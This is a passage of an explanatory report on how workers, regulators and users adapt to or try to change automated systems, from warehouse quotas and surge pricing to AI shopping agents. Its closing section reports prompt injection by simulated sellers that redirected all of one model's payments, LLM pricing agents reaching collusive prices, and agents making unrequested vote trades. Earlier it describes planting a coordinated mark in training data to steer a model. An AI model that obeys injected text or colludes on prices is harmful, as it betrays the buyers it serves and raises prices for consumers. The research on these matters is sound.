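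Academic work supports the general picture more than it supports the numbers. In *Your Order, Their Labor* (2019), Ping Sun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described how the platforms' software controlled riders' time and how riders developed "organic algorithms", their own methods for managing the software and sometimes getting around it. Sun was also one of Renwu's main experts, so her work isn't an independent check. Meituan confirmed one part of the loop in 2021, when it said that one of its several methods for estimating delivery times was a model trained on past deliveries. By then it was using the longest of the estimates, which it presented as a safeguard for riders.

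To measure the loop properly, a researcher would need satellite records showing which trips involved traffic violations, and would have to recalculate the limits without those trips. Only the companies have these records.

Couriers elsewhere may have more freedom. Cheon and Erickson cite research by Kusk and Bossen on food couriers under "lenient algorithmic management". These couriers chose their jobs, hours and vehicles to suit the software, and learned how largely from one another.

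### How drivers learned the pricing rules

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft have to persuade drivers to accept trips, so their drivers spend much of their effort working out which trips are worth taking. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), by Cook, Diamond and colleagues, analysed data on more than a million American Uber drivers. Those who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned 14 per cent more per hour than those with fewer than 100, partly because they had learned where and when to drive and which trips to refuse or cancel.

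Some drivers also learned to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 drivers for *Working with Machines*. At the time, drivers could get a guaranteed hourly payment if they stayed available and accepted nearly every request. One driver parked between other drivers' cars so that requests would go to them instead, which let him collect the payment without driving anyone.

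Drivers can also act together. Uber raises fares when there are too few drivers to meet demand, which it calls surge pricing. Suppose 30 drivers are waiting at an airport for 20 passengers. There is no shortage, so the fare stays low. But if all the drivers sign out just before the passengers request rides, the software registers 20 requests and no drivers. The fare goes up, and the drivers sign back in to collect it.

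When Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson studied Uber drivers in New York and London for *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), they found drivers organising log-offs to trigger surge pricing. In an online forum, one driver urged the others to stay logged off until the surge. Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed. In 2019, the television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were doing it several times a night. The drivers knew when flights landed and told the station that they could add $10 or more to a fare. They said they did it because their pay was low.

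Logging off together is gaming, because just as many drivers are available as before. It is difficult to sustain, since a driver who stays signed in can take a passenger while the others wait. It is easier at an airport, where drivers wait in one place, can see each other and expect to meet again the next night. The interviews and news reports show that log-offs happened, but not how often they worked or how much they cost passengers.

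Companies adjust their rules in response to drivers' strategies. Uber used to multiply fares during a surge, so a doubled fare added $40 to a $40 trip but only $6 to a $6 trip. Drivers had a reason to refuse short trips and wait for a long one before the surge ended. In *Driver Surge Pricing* (2022), Garg and Nazerzadeh showed mathematically why multiplying fares encourages this. Their work informed Uber's switch to adding an amount that depends much less on trip length, which made short trips more worthwhile and gave drivers less reason to refuse them.

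More recently, drivers have found the rules harder to learn. In 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain, which replaced a fairly predictable rate for time and distance with a separate calculation for each trip. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers before and after the change. Hourly pay fell and became less predictable, drivers waited longer for jobs, and Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent. The drivers had volunteered their data, and the study had no comparison group, so other changes in the market may have contributed. An experienced driver's knowledge of the old rates is less useful if each offer depends on a calculation that drivers can't see.

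### What the software learns from each response

Workers can follow the software's instructions, work around them by doing the job differently, game the software by changing only the measurements it records, or quit. Each response leaves different data for the next version of the software.

| Response | Example | What the data suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A picker speeds up to avoid a warning | People can work at this speed |
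| Recorded workaround | A packer takes a larger box | The instruction was hard to follow |
| Unrecorded workaround | A rider runs a red light, or a picker skips the ladder | The job takes less time than it safely does |
| Gaming | Drivers sign out together | Drivers are scarce |
| Quitting | The slowest picker leaves | The team has become faster |

Whether a company can tell the two kinds of workaround apart depends on what it chooses to record. Alibaba could learn from its packers because its data showed which box they used. If a scanner records only the time between two items, the company can't tell a skilled picker from one who is risking a fall. An engineer who looked only at the times would conclude that the safety rules don't slow workers down.

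When slower workers quit, the standard can rise even if nobody works faster. Suppose five pickers handle 200, 250, 260, 270 and 320 items an hour, an average of 260. If the slowest leaves because her back hurts, the average rises to 275. A company that bases its standard on the team's performance would then expect more from the four who stayed. It would no longer have data from the people who could show that the standard is too high, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

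Resistance and compliance can also overlap. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people turned tedious work into a game of beating their quotas. The game gave them some satisfaction and a sense of control, but it also increased the company's output. Cheon and Erickson think the "tricks" Amazon workers use against the tracking system are similar, since most help keep productivity high. They therefore doubt the company will bother to stop these tricks.

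Amazon also provides its own optional computer games at some workstations, in which workers advance by completing tasks faster. The company says the games are meant to make work more engaging, not to speed people up, but an internal auditing tool seen by the Senate committee attributed a 20 per cent increase in productivity over time to them. One worker said the games broke up the monotony but had also taken a serious toll on her body.

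### Warehouses that need fewer people

Amazon has about a million robots and 1.6 million employees, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon planned to avoid more than 600,000 hires in the United States by 2033. Its most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, employed a quarter fewer people than it would have needed without the new machines, and Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

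*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robotic arms, in October 2025. By the following February, Amazon had stopped using it in its operations. The announcement also introduced Project Eluna, an AI agent that advises the people who run a warehouse, so software is beginning to guide supervisors' decisions as well as pickers' movements.

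For now, automation is changing what many of the remaining workers do. At a large robotic warehouse in Tracy, California, more of the jobs involve monitoring, maintaining and repairing machines, according to *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026). Freeing a jammed robot is harder to time than picking, because the worker doesn't scan an item every eight seconds. But software can record how long the robot was stopped, and a manager could easily turn that into a target.

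## Have people managed to change these systems instead of adapting to them?

Drivers who log off together to push up a fare don't change Uber's pricing rules. Other people have tried to change the rules of automated systems, through regulators, courts, rival companies and organised groups of users. It is usually easy to find out whether they got a new rule, but much harder to find out whether it saved anyone money or prevented an injury. In several of these cases there seem to be no public figures on these effects.

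### Pausing the market

After the Flash Crash of 2010, American regulators wanted to stop shares from trading at absurd prices such as a cent. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes whenever the price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. By the end of the year, the SEC had banned the placeholder quotes that had produced the strangest prices.

Since 2013 exchanges have used a price band instead. A large company's shares normally can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $20, someone who sells with a market order can't get less than $19, even if the next bid is one cent. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes, which gives people time to work out what is happening.

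Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. The fall on 6 May 2010 had been too small to trigger the old rule. The new rule halts trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, and it did so four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

The bands do what regulators asked for, but they have also caused problems. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. An index fund is worth as much as the shares it holds, so when many of those shares stopped trading, market makers could no longer tell what the fund was worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. The bands also rely on software. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes them let Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares trade at about $185 instead of more than $600,000, and the New York Stock Exchange had to cancel the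 trades.

China had a worse experience with a rule, introduced in January 2016, that paused the market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after 7 per cent. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, but an investor who expects the market to close has good reason to sell first. The two thresholds were so close together that the pause served as a warning of the closure.

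### Slowing the race

Market-wide crashes are rare, but trading firms race each other on speed all day. The exchange IEX, which opened as a private trading venue in 2013 and became a full exchange in 2016, tried to protect investors from this race by slowing everyone down. It sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second.

The delay works because it doesn't apply to IEX's own computer. An investor can leave an order with IEX that is always priced halfway between the market's best bid and best offer. When prices move on other exchanges, IEX reprices this order at once. A fast trader who sees the same move and tries to trade at the old price has to go through the coil, so the trader's order arrives after the price has changed.

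This doesn't help a market maker who wants to cancel an ordinary offer, because the cancellation goes through the same coil as the order racing to accept it. In 2020 IEX added a type of order that its computer reprices when it predicts the market is about to move. Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, sued the SEC for approving it and lost in 2022. Investors who dislike the race can trade on IEX, but it handles only a few per cent of American share trading. The New York Stock Exchange copied the delay on one of its smaller exchanges in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

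Budish, Cramton and Shim, who had found that faster equipment didn't shrink the profits from the race, proposed a more thorough change called frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A market maker whose offer is suddenly too cheap then usually has time to cancel it. If she doesn't, several takers who know what the shares are worth have to outbid each other, so the price rises and she loses little or nothing. Being five millionths of a second faster helps only if the news arrives in the last five millionths of a second before the auction, which has a one in 20,000 chance of happening.

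No major stock exchange now uses frequent auctions as its main way of trading. Taiwan, which used to hold an auction every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Some European exchanges run very short auctions alongside their order books, but these grew mainly after the European Union limited trading in dark pools in 2018, so many of their users were probably looking for another place to hide large orders.

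One reasonable objection to batch auctions is that a market maker who buys shares in one may want to hedge by selling futures immediately, which is awkward if the two markets trade on different schedules. But Budish, Lee and Shim later gave a simpler explanation for why exchanges haven't adopted them. Exchanges sell fast connections and price data to firms competing on speed, and a successful batch auction would make these worth much less. A new exchange could try it, but if it proved popular, the established exchanges could copy it before the newcomer had earned back its costs. Investors would gain only about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, which is too little for most of them to notice or campaign for.

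### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The rule has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023. On Facebook and Instagram, people can see posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and on TikTok they can see videos that are popular in their area and around the world.

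There seem to be no public figures for how many Europeans use these options. In Gauthier and colleagues' American study of X, about a quarter of participants already used the chronological feed before the experiment, but X puts that option at the top of the screen, and X users may not be typical.

Most people never change a default, so it matters where a company puts the choice. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram hid the option of a feed without profiling and went back to the profiled feed when a user reopened the app. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember what people had chosen. Meta said it would appeal. It has a commercial reason to resist, because people in the 2020 election experiment spent less time on its platforms when they had a chronological feed.

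The law lets people avoid the company's predictions but gives them no say in what the main ranking rewards. A viewer who wants a personalised feed that gives less weight to angry comments can get one only if the platform offers it.

### Quotas in Californian warehouses

California's legislators tried to regulate the pace of warehouse work in 2021 with a law called AB 701. According to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report*, it covers employers with at least 100 workers in one warehouse or 1,000 across several. These employers must tell each worker in writing what her quota is and what can happen if she misses it. The quota can't keep her from taking her breaks, walking to the toilet or following safety rules. If she thinks it does, she can ask for the last 90 days of her speed records.

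The law, *PART 8.6. Warehouse Distribution Centers*, also presumes that an employer is retaliating if it takes action against a worker within 90 days of her first request that year or of a complaint about a quota. After a complaint, officials can demand the warehouse's quota and speed records.

In the law's first year, the Labor Commissioner's Office received 168 reports of violations, and more than half were allegations that quotas kept people from working safely. The office wrote to 1,105 employers to ask about their quotas, and 361 replied. By late December its investigators had visited 654 employers but still had no data on quotas in the warehouses with the highest injury rates. Before the law took effect, a worker advocate had warned that there would never be enough enforcement agents, according to the Californian public broadcaster KQED.

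The largest case came in May 2024, when the office cited Amazon for not giving written quotas to workers at two warehouses over a period of less than five months. According to 404 Media, the office counted 59,017 violations at $100 each, or about $5.9 million. That is less than six minutes of sales at Amazon's average rate in 2023. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, so the penalty was roughly $2,000 per worker.

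Amazon appealed on the grounds that it compares workers with their colleagues instead of setting fixed quotas. The Labor Commissioner replied that the law was meant to cover exactly this kind of system. The dispute matters because an employer whose standard follows its workers' average speed can truthfully say it doesn't know what next week's standard will be.

Fortune (2024) lists similar laws in Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington. Amazon has disputed what counts as a quota in other states too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fights States on Defining Quotas in Warehouse Safety Laws*. New York's legislators responded with a second bill, which would go further than California's main disclosure rule by requiring employers to consult an outside expert and workers' representatives about what speed is reasonable before setting quotas.

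It isn't clear that any of this has made pickers slower or safer. Researchers could compare injury rates in California with those in states without such a law, before and after 2022, although Amazon was changing its warehouses everywhere at the same time.

### Delivery deadlines in China

Chinese delivery companies reacted within days to a 2020 article about riders who broke traffic rules to meet shrinking time limits. Ele.me said it would add a button for customers willing to wait five or ten minutes longer. Many people objected that the company was asking customers to fix a problem its own software had created. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway.

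In July 2021, several government departments then told platforms not to base riders' targets on the "strictest algorithm" and to relax time limits. Since March 2022, national rules on algorithms have also required companies to protect workers' pay and rest when they use software to schedule work.

Meituan's most useful change was probably to start setting its delivery time limit by the longest of several estimates, one of which was based on distance. The distance-based estimate keeps the limit from shrinking as riders hurry, provided that Meituan doesn't calculate it from the same hurried trips.

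In late 2024, during a new government campaign about algorithms, Meituan said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025 and use a points system instead. Riders who arrived late because they stopped at a red light would no longer lose money immediately. But if points affect their later earnings, they still have a reason to hurry. Anyone paid per delivery also earns more by riding faster, even without a deadline. There seem to be no public figures on whether the changes made the roads safer.

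### The European directive that most countries haven't adopted

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to give them more power over the software. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). Workers can also find out about automated systems, contest important decisions and ask a person to review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

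The 27 EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the platform work directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. In most other countries, a courier can't yet rely on the directive in court against a private company.

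No government voted against the directive, and only Germany abstained. Governments that approve an EU rule can still delay implementing it at home with few immediate consequences, although the European Commission can eventually take them to court. Unions also warn that some countries plan to use the directive's implementation to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

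Platforms may be able to avoid much of the directive even in countries that adopt it. In German food delivery, many riders work for subcontractors. These riders may already be employees, but their employers are small firms that didn't write the software and can't change it. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, agree that banning subcontracting would help.

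### Changing what a model learns

Laws take years, so some computer scientists have asked whether users could change a system through the data they give it. A single person's data hardly affects a model trained on millions of records. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out what a coordinated group could do.

A website for freelancers might train a model on 100,000 CVs to recognise people's skills. Suppose an unusual formatting mark appears by chance in ten of them, and a hundred freelancers agree to add the mark to their CVs and list "web developer" as a skill. About 100 of the 110 CVs with the mark then belong to people who say they are web developers. A model that fits the data well will learn to associate the mark with that skill, and will tend to label anyone who uses it a web developer.

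Hardt and colleagues prove that the group's success rate, S, is at least

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α − ε/(1 − ε)

Here α is the group's share of the population and ξ is how often the mark appears by chance. Among people who have the mark by chance, Δ is how much more likely another label is than the one the group wants, and it can't exceed 1. ε measures how far the model is from the best possible one. In the example, α is 0.001 and ξ is 0.0001. Even if Δ is 1, the best possible model will give the label the group wants to at least 90 per cent of people who add the mark. If the mark were ten times as common, the group would need about 1,000 members for the same guarantee.

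The researchers tested this on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing platform, using a small language model and more than 2,000 training runs. When group members changed both their text and their listed skills, fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs (under 0.5 per cent) were enough. When only people who already had the skill took part and changed only their text, the group needed about 10 per cent of those people, or 1 to 5 per cent of all the CVs. The model then included the skill among its predictions but often didn't rank it first.

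The second result is probably the better guide to real platforms, because people often can't choose the label. A driver, for example, can choose which trips she accepts but not the rating a passenger gives her. The experiment also used a fixed set of CVs, and no company was trying to stop the group.

Instead of planting a mark, a group can try to make a model ignore something, such as the length of a video. To do this, its members need to know how videos would be labelled if length were not taken into account, which they can estimate by pooling their data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* reports that researchers have also studied how listeners could get neglected artists recommended more often and how drivers could raise ride-hailing prices.

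### What defeats a group

A group fails if its mark is too common or if the rest of the data strongly indicates another label. It also does worse against a poorly trained model, which may not learn the mark. Sloppy coordination also weakens a group. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group that supplied 0.25 per cent of the data with few mistakes did better than one twice as large whose members made many.

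Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a group succeeded nearly every time on its own but only about a quarter of the time when a second group was active. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) shows that a company also weakens groups when it limits how much any one record can affect the model, which is normally a way to protect privacy. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to groups than smaller ones.

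The oldest obstacle is that people can benefit without joining. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each member, the burden of joining is 0.3 on the same scale, and outsiders get half the benefit that members do. A person is then better off joining only if the group is already more than 60 per cent successful, because at 60 per cent the extra benefit of membership is half of 0.6, which only equals the burden. The first members lose by taking part, so somebody has to persuade or pay them until the group is large enough to attract others. If outsiders got the full benefit, nobody would ever be better off joining.

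A group that succeeds may also harm people who had no part in the dispute. If freelancers use the mark to claim skills they don't have, clients hire the wrong people, and honest web developers lose work.

### How this differs from a strike

Strikers withhold something the company needs, and a strike usually takes many people to succeed. If two per cent of a warehouse's pickers stay at home, the others can cover for them. A "data strike", in which users stop supplying data, also needs many people, because a model trained on 98 per cent of the records is usually almost as good. Planting a mark in the data works with few people because the model learns a new pattern from it where there is little other evidence.

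Strikers can demand anything the company is able to grant, including higher pay, slower work or a different manager, while freelancers who use a secret mark can change only what the model predicts. The freelancers can't negotiate over the mark, because the company could remove it as soon as it found out. Strikers can bargain openly, and when a strike ends in a contract, the gains last after the software changes.

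In a campaign called #DeclineNow, which began in 2019, American couriers for the delivery company DoorDash urged each other to refuse any order that paid less than $7, hoping that its software would learn to offer more. They were both withholding labour and changing the data the software learned from. However, DoorDash gave certain privileges only to couriers who accepted at least 70 per cent of orders, and every courier who took a low-paying order undermined those who refused. There is no good evidence that average pay rose.

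Conventional organising is slow too. In June 2026 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken federal law by refusing to recognise a union and ordered it to bargain with the Teamsters. Dent (2026) warns in *Amazon ordered to bargain with Teamsters in case that could set back* that the case could still hurt unions.

### Why some attempts got further

Visible harm clearly makes a system easier to change. Shares that sold for a cent and riders who died in traffic got regulators' attention in a way that the small cost of the speed race in trading never has. But visibility isn't enough, because warehouse injuries are visible too, and the main result in California so far has been a disputed fine.

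What regulators can ask for depends heavily on their access to the system. The SEC could reconstruct the Flash Crash from trading records and write a rule about prices in a five-minute window. California's investigators had to start by asking employers in writing whether they had quotas.

It is less clear how much influence people gain when a system still depends on their work, but they seem to gain it mainly when they can go to a rival or act together. When the retailer JD.com entered food delivery in February 2025 and promised its full-time riders social insurance, Meituan, which also needs riders, quickly made a similar promise. Amazon needs pickers too, but it can replace one who leaves far more easily than it could replace a whole shift that walked out.

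How much the operator stands to lose may explain more than any of these. Trading firms and exchanges lost little from price bands, which also spared them from cancelling thousands of trades. Alibaba and Uber changed their software to suit what packers and drivers were doing because this made their own operations work better. Batch auctions would have cost exchanges a source of income, and users spend less time on Meta's platforms when the feed is chronological. Meituan did give up something it wanted, but the government could have forced it to.

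These cases are too few and too varied for any single explanation to be certain. But none of the successful attempts gave the people affected a say in what the system was for. The price bands stop trades at the wrong price and the longer time limits give riders a few more minutes, but the trading firms and delivery companies still choose what their software is designed to achieve.

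## What changes when AI agents trade with one another?

Drivers, riders and viewers who tried to change an automated system usually needed the support of a regulator, a court or a large group. AI agents seem to offer individuals help, because a shopper can send her own software to deal with a shop's software. Whether this gives her more control depends on how the two programs interact and on what the company that built hers wants from it.

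### How an agent buys dinner

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated market where AI agents handle purchases from start to finish. For example, a woman might ask her agent to order empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. Her agent searches a catalogue for restaurants and writes to some of them to ask about parking and prices, and each restaurant's own agent replies. A restaurant that wants the order sends a proposal listing the dishes, quantities and prices. Her agent can bargain, wait for other proposals, or accept one by paying for it.

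A real restaurant would also need to know that a person had authorised the payment. Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents. It uses "mandates", cryptographically signed records of what an agent may buy.

In most shopping by AI agents so far, only the buyer has had an agent. The agent reads web pages designed for people and presses the same buttons a person would.

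### How many people use them

Personal agents reached a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. In September Meta released Muse, a free agent that can arrange purchases (Hutchinson, *Meta launches Muse personal AI*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, later the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to those paying $20, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts its user connects.

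These figures are weak evidence of how much agents spend, because someone can open an account and never let the agent buy anything. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable worldwide data on the tasks people delegate to AI don't exist yet. The best evidence on how agents trade with each other therefore comes from experiments.

### What economists expect to gain

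Someone with an old desk that a stranger would buy for $20 may throw it away, because advertising it and haggling would take an evening. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the trouble of finding someone to trade with, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce these costs. More people would then sell their old desks. Markets could also use more detailed information about what people want, because agents don't get tired of answering questions.

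Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, everyone's agent can apply for every job, and employers can no longer tell who is interested. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. The researchers leave open whether people would be better off overall.

Bansal and colleagues expect the largest gains when both sides have agents. A restaurant's website may not mention every variation the kitchen would agree to, and few people call twenty restaurants to ask. An agent can ask them all with little effort.

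Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, focus more on who designs such a market. They distinguish planned agent economies from those that arise without planning, and ask how easily trouble could spread from agents' markets to the rest of the economy. They think we are heading for an unplanned agent economy with few barriers to that spread. In their view, a planned one could coordinate large numbers of agents on shared goals, such as scientific problems. They also suggest giving every user's agent the same budget, so that rich people's agents can't outbid everyone else's.

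In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh mostly set out open questions. Agents that carry out long, complex tasks with little supervision could change what companies do for themselves and what they buy from others. Trade also depends on legal institutions. A customer can sue a company that cheats her because it has a registered name and assets, and they consider what agents would need in place of these.

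*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), a theoretical paper by Cai, Lu and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that everyone would gain. In its model, two participants consider that money they spend on each other may not come back. Neither buys from the other unless both would at least double what they get for each dollar. With more participants, very powerful agents may contribute nothing to weaker ones, because the weaker ones stop buying from them. But the model fixes the value of what a dollar buys, so a powerful agent can't win customers back by cutting prices, as a real seller could.

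### A market with 300 restaurants

Bansal and colleagues tested some of these hopes with up to 100 simulated customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services and one or two extras, such as free parking. Getting everything was worth twice the usual price to the customer, and getting only part of it was worth nothing. For dishes that usually cost $12, a customer whose agent paid $11 gained $13 if the restaurant met the whole request, but lost $11 if it turned out not to have the parking she wanted.

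When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading models did worse, but they still did better than a customer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking for extras.

More choice left customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results.

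One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues found that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant facing such customers would gain more from answering faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices. Trading firms had a similar incentive to compete on speed.

Some of the simulated restaurants also tried to cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the customer's agent in text it will read. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tricks, but prompt injection could redirect every payment GPT-4o made.

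All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best models are much more capable. The numbers are therefore a record of how early agents behaved and a guide to faults to look for in newer ones.

### What shopping agents choose

A shopper who asks for "a good stapler" leaves most of the decision to her agent. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied how three models made such decisions in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, and told each agent to choose something suitable for a typical person. They shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels to measure the effect of each change separately.

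The models differed in which products they chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some stapler brands never sold. The table shows how each change, made on its own, would affect a product that an agent chooses 10 per cent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
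| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents trusted the shop's own recommendation far more than they distrusted advertising. They responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do.

A product's position on the page also affected whether the agents bought it. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row could make Claude Sonnet 4 five times as likely to buy it. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still preferred certain positions when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data.

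Newer models made fewer simple mistakes, such as missing the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, but position preferences may not disappear in the same way. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and sales moved between products. For a seller, this would be like all the customers changing their habits overnight. Researchers would have to test each new model again to find its position preferences.

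### When agents bargained for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained with the others without consulting its owner. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the actual goods.

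The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. People were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

The researchers also ran three other versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of the four versions, a random half of the participants had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

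People hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once the researchers controlled for people's asking prices.

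The volunteers traded cheap goods with colleagues at the company that makes the model, so strangers trading for a living might get quite different results. Still, everyone had the same $100, which suggests that the equal budgets Tomasev and colleagues propose wouldn't be enough to make bargaining equal. The result also matters for products people use now. Forlini reports that in November, OpenAI began sending some of the Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than its top model. OpenAI says its latest models do better on demanding tasks while producing less text, so users may lose nothing, but if the switch did get them worse deals, they might not find out.

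Agents may also make arrangements that nobody asked for. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), Zhang and Shang ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents that needed energy to keep going and earned it by solving cybersecurity problems. Only three problems were available each day. The agents gave and lent each other energy, and a few traded votes for access to work. When the winner of an election could assign the work, inequality rose, but work went unassigned on fewer days. Agents traded votes only three times in the six main worlds where the winner had this power. No human owners were involved, so the study can't show what such deals would cost a customer.

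### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists have a longer record of pricing programs competing with one another. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated companies whose programs set prices by trial and error. The programs could see each other's past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

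They typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that perfect cooperation would have brought. If two companies would each earn $100 a day by competing and $150 by acting as a single monopoly, capturing 70 to 90 per cent of the extra $50 would give each company $135 to $145.

To find out how the programs kept prices high, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the old price. The programs had learned to make undercutting unprofitable. Human cartels do the same, but competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement, and these programs had not made one.

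Learning this typically took about 850,000 rounds, which is more than a year and a half if prices change every minute. Few companies would wait that long while a program experimented with their prices. But Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

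Evidence also comes from real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first published in 2020. No public record showed which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In that first version, they estimated that adopting the software raised a station's profit margin by 9 per cent on average, but only if it had competitors nearby. Where there were just two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

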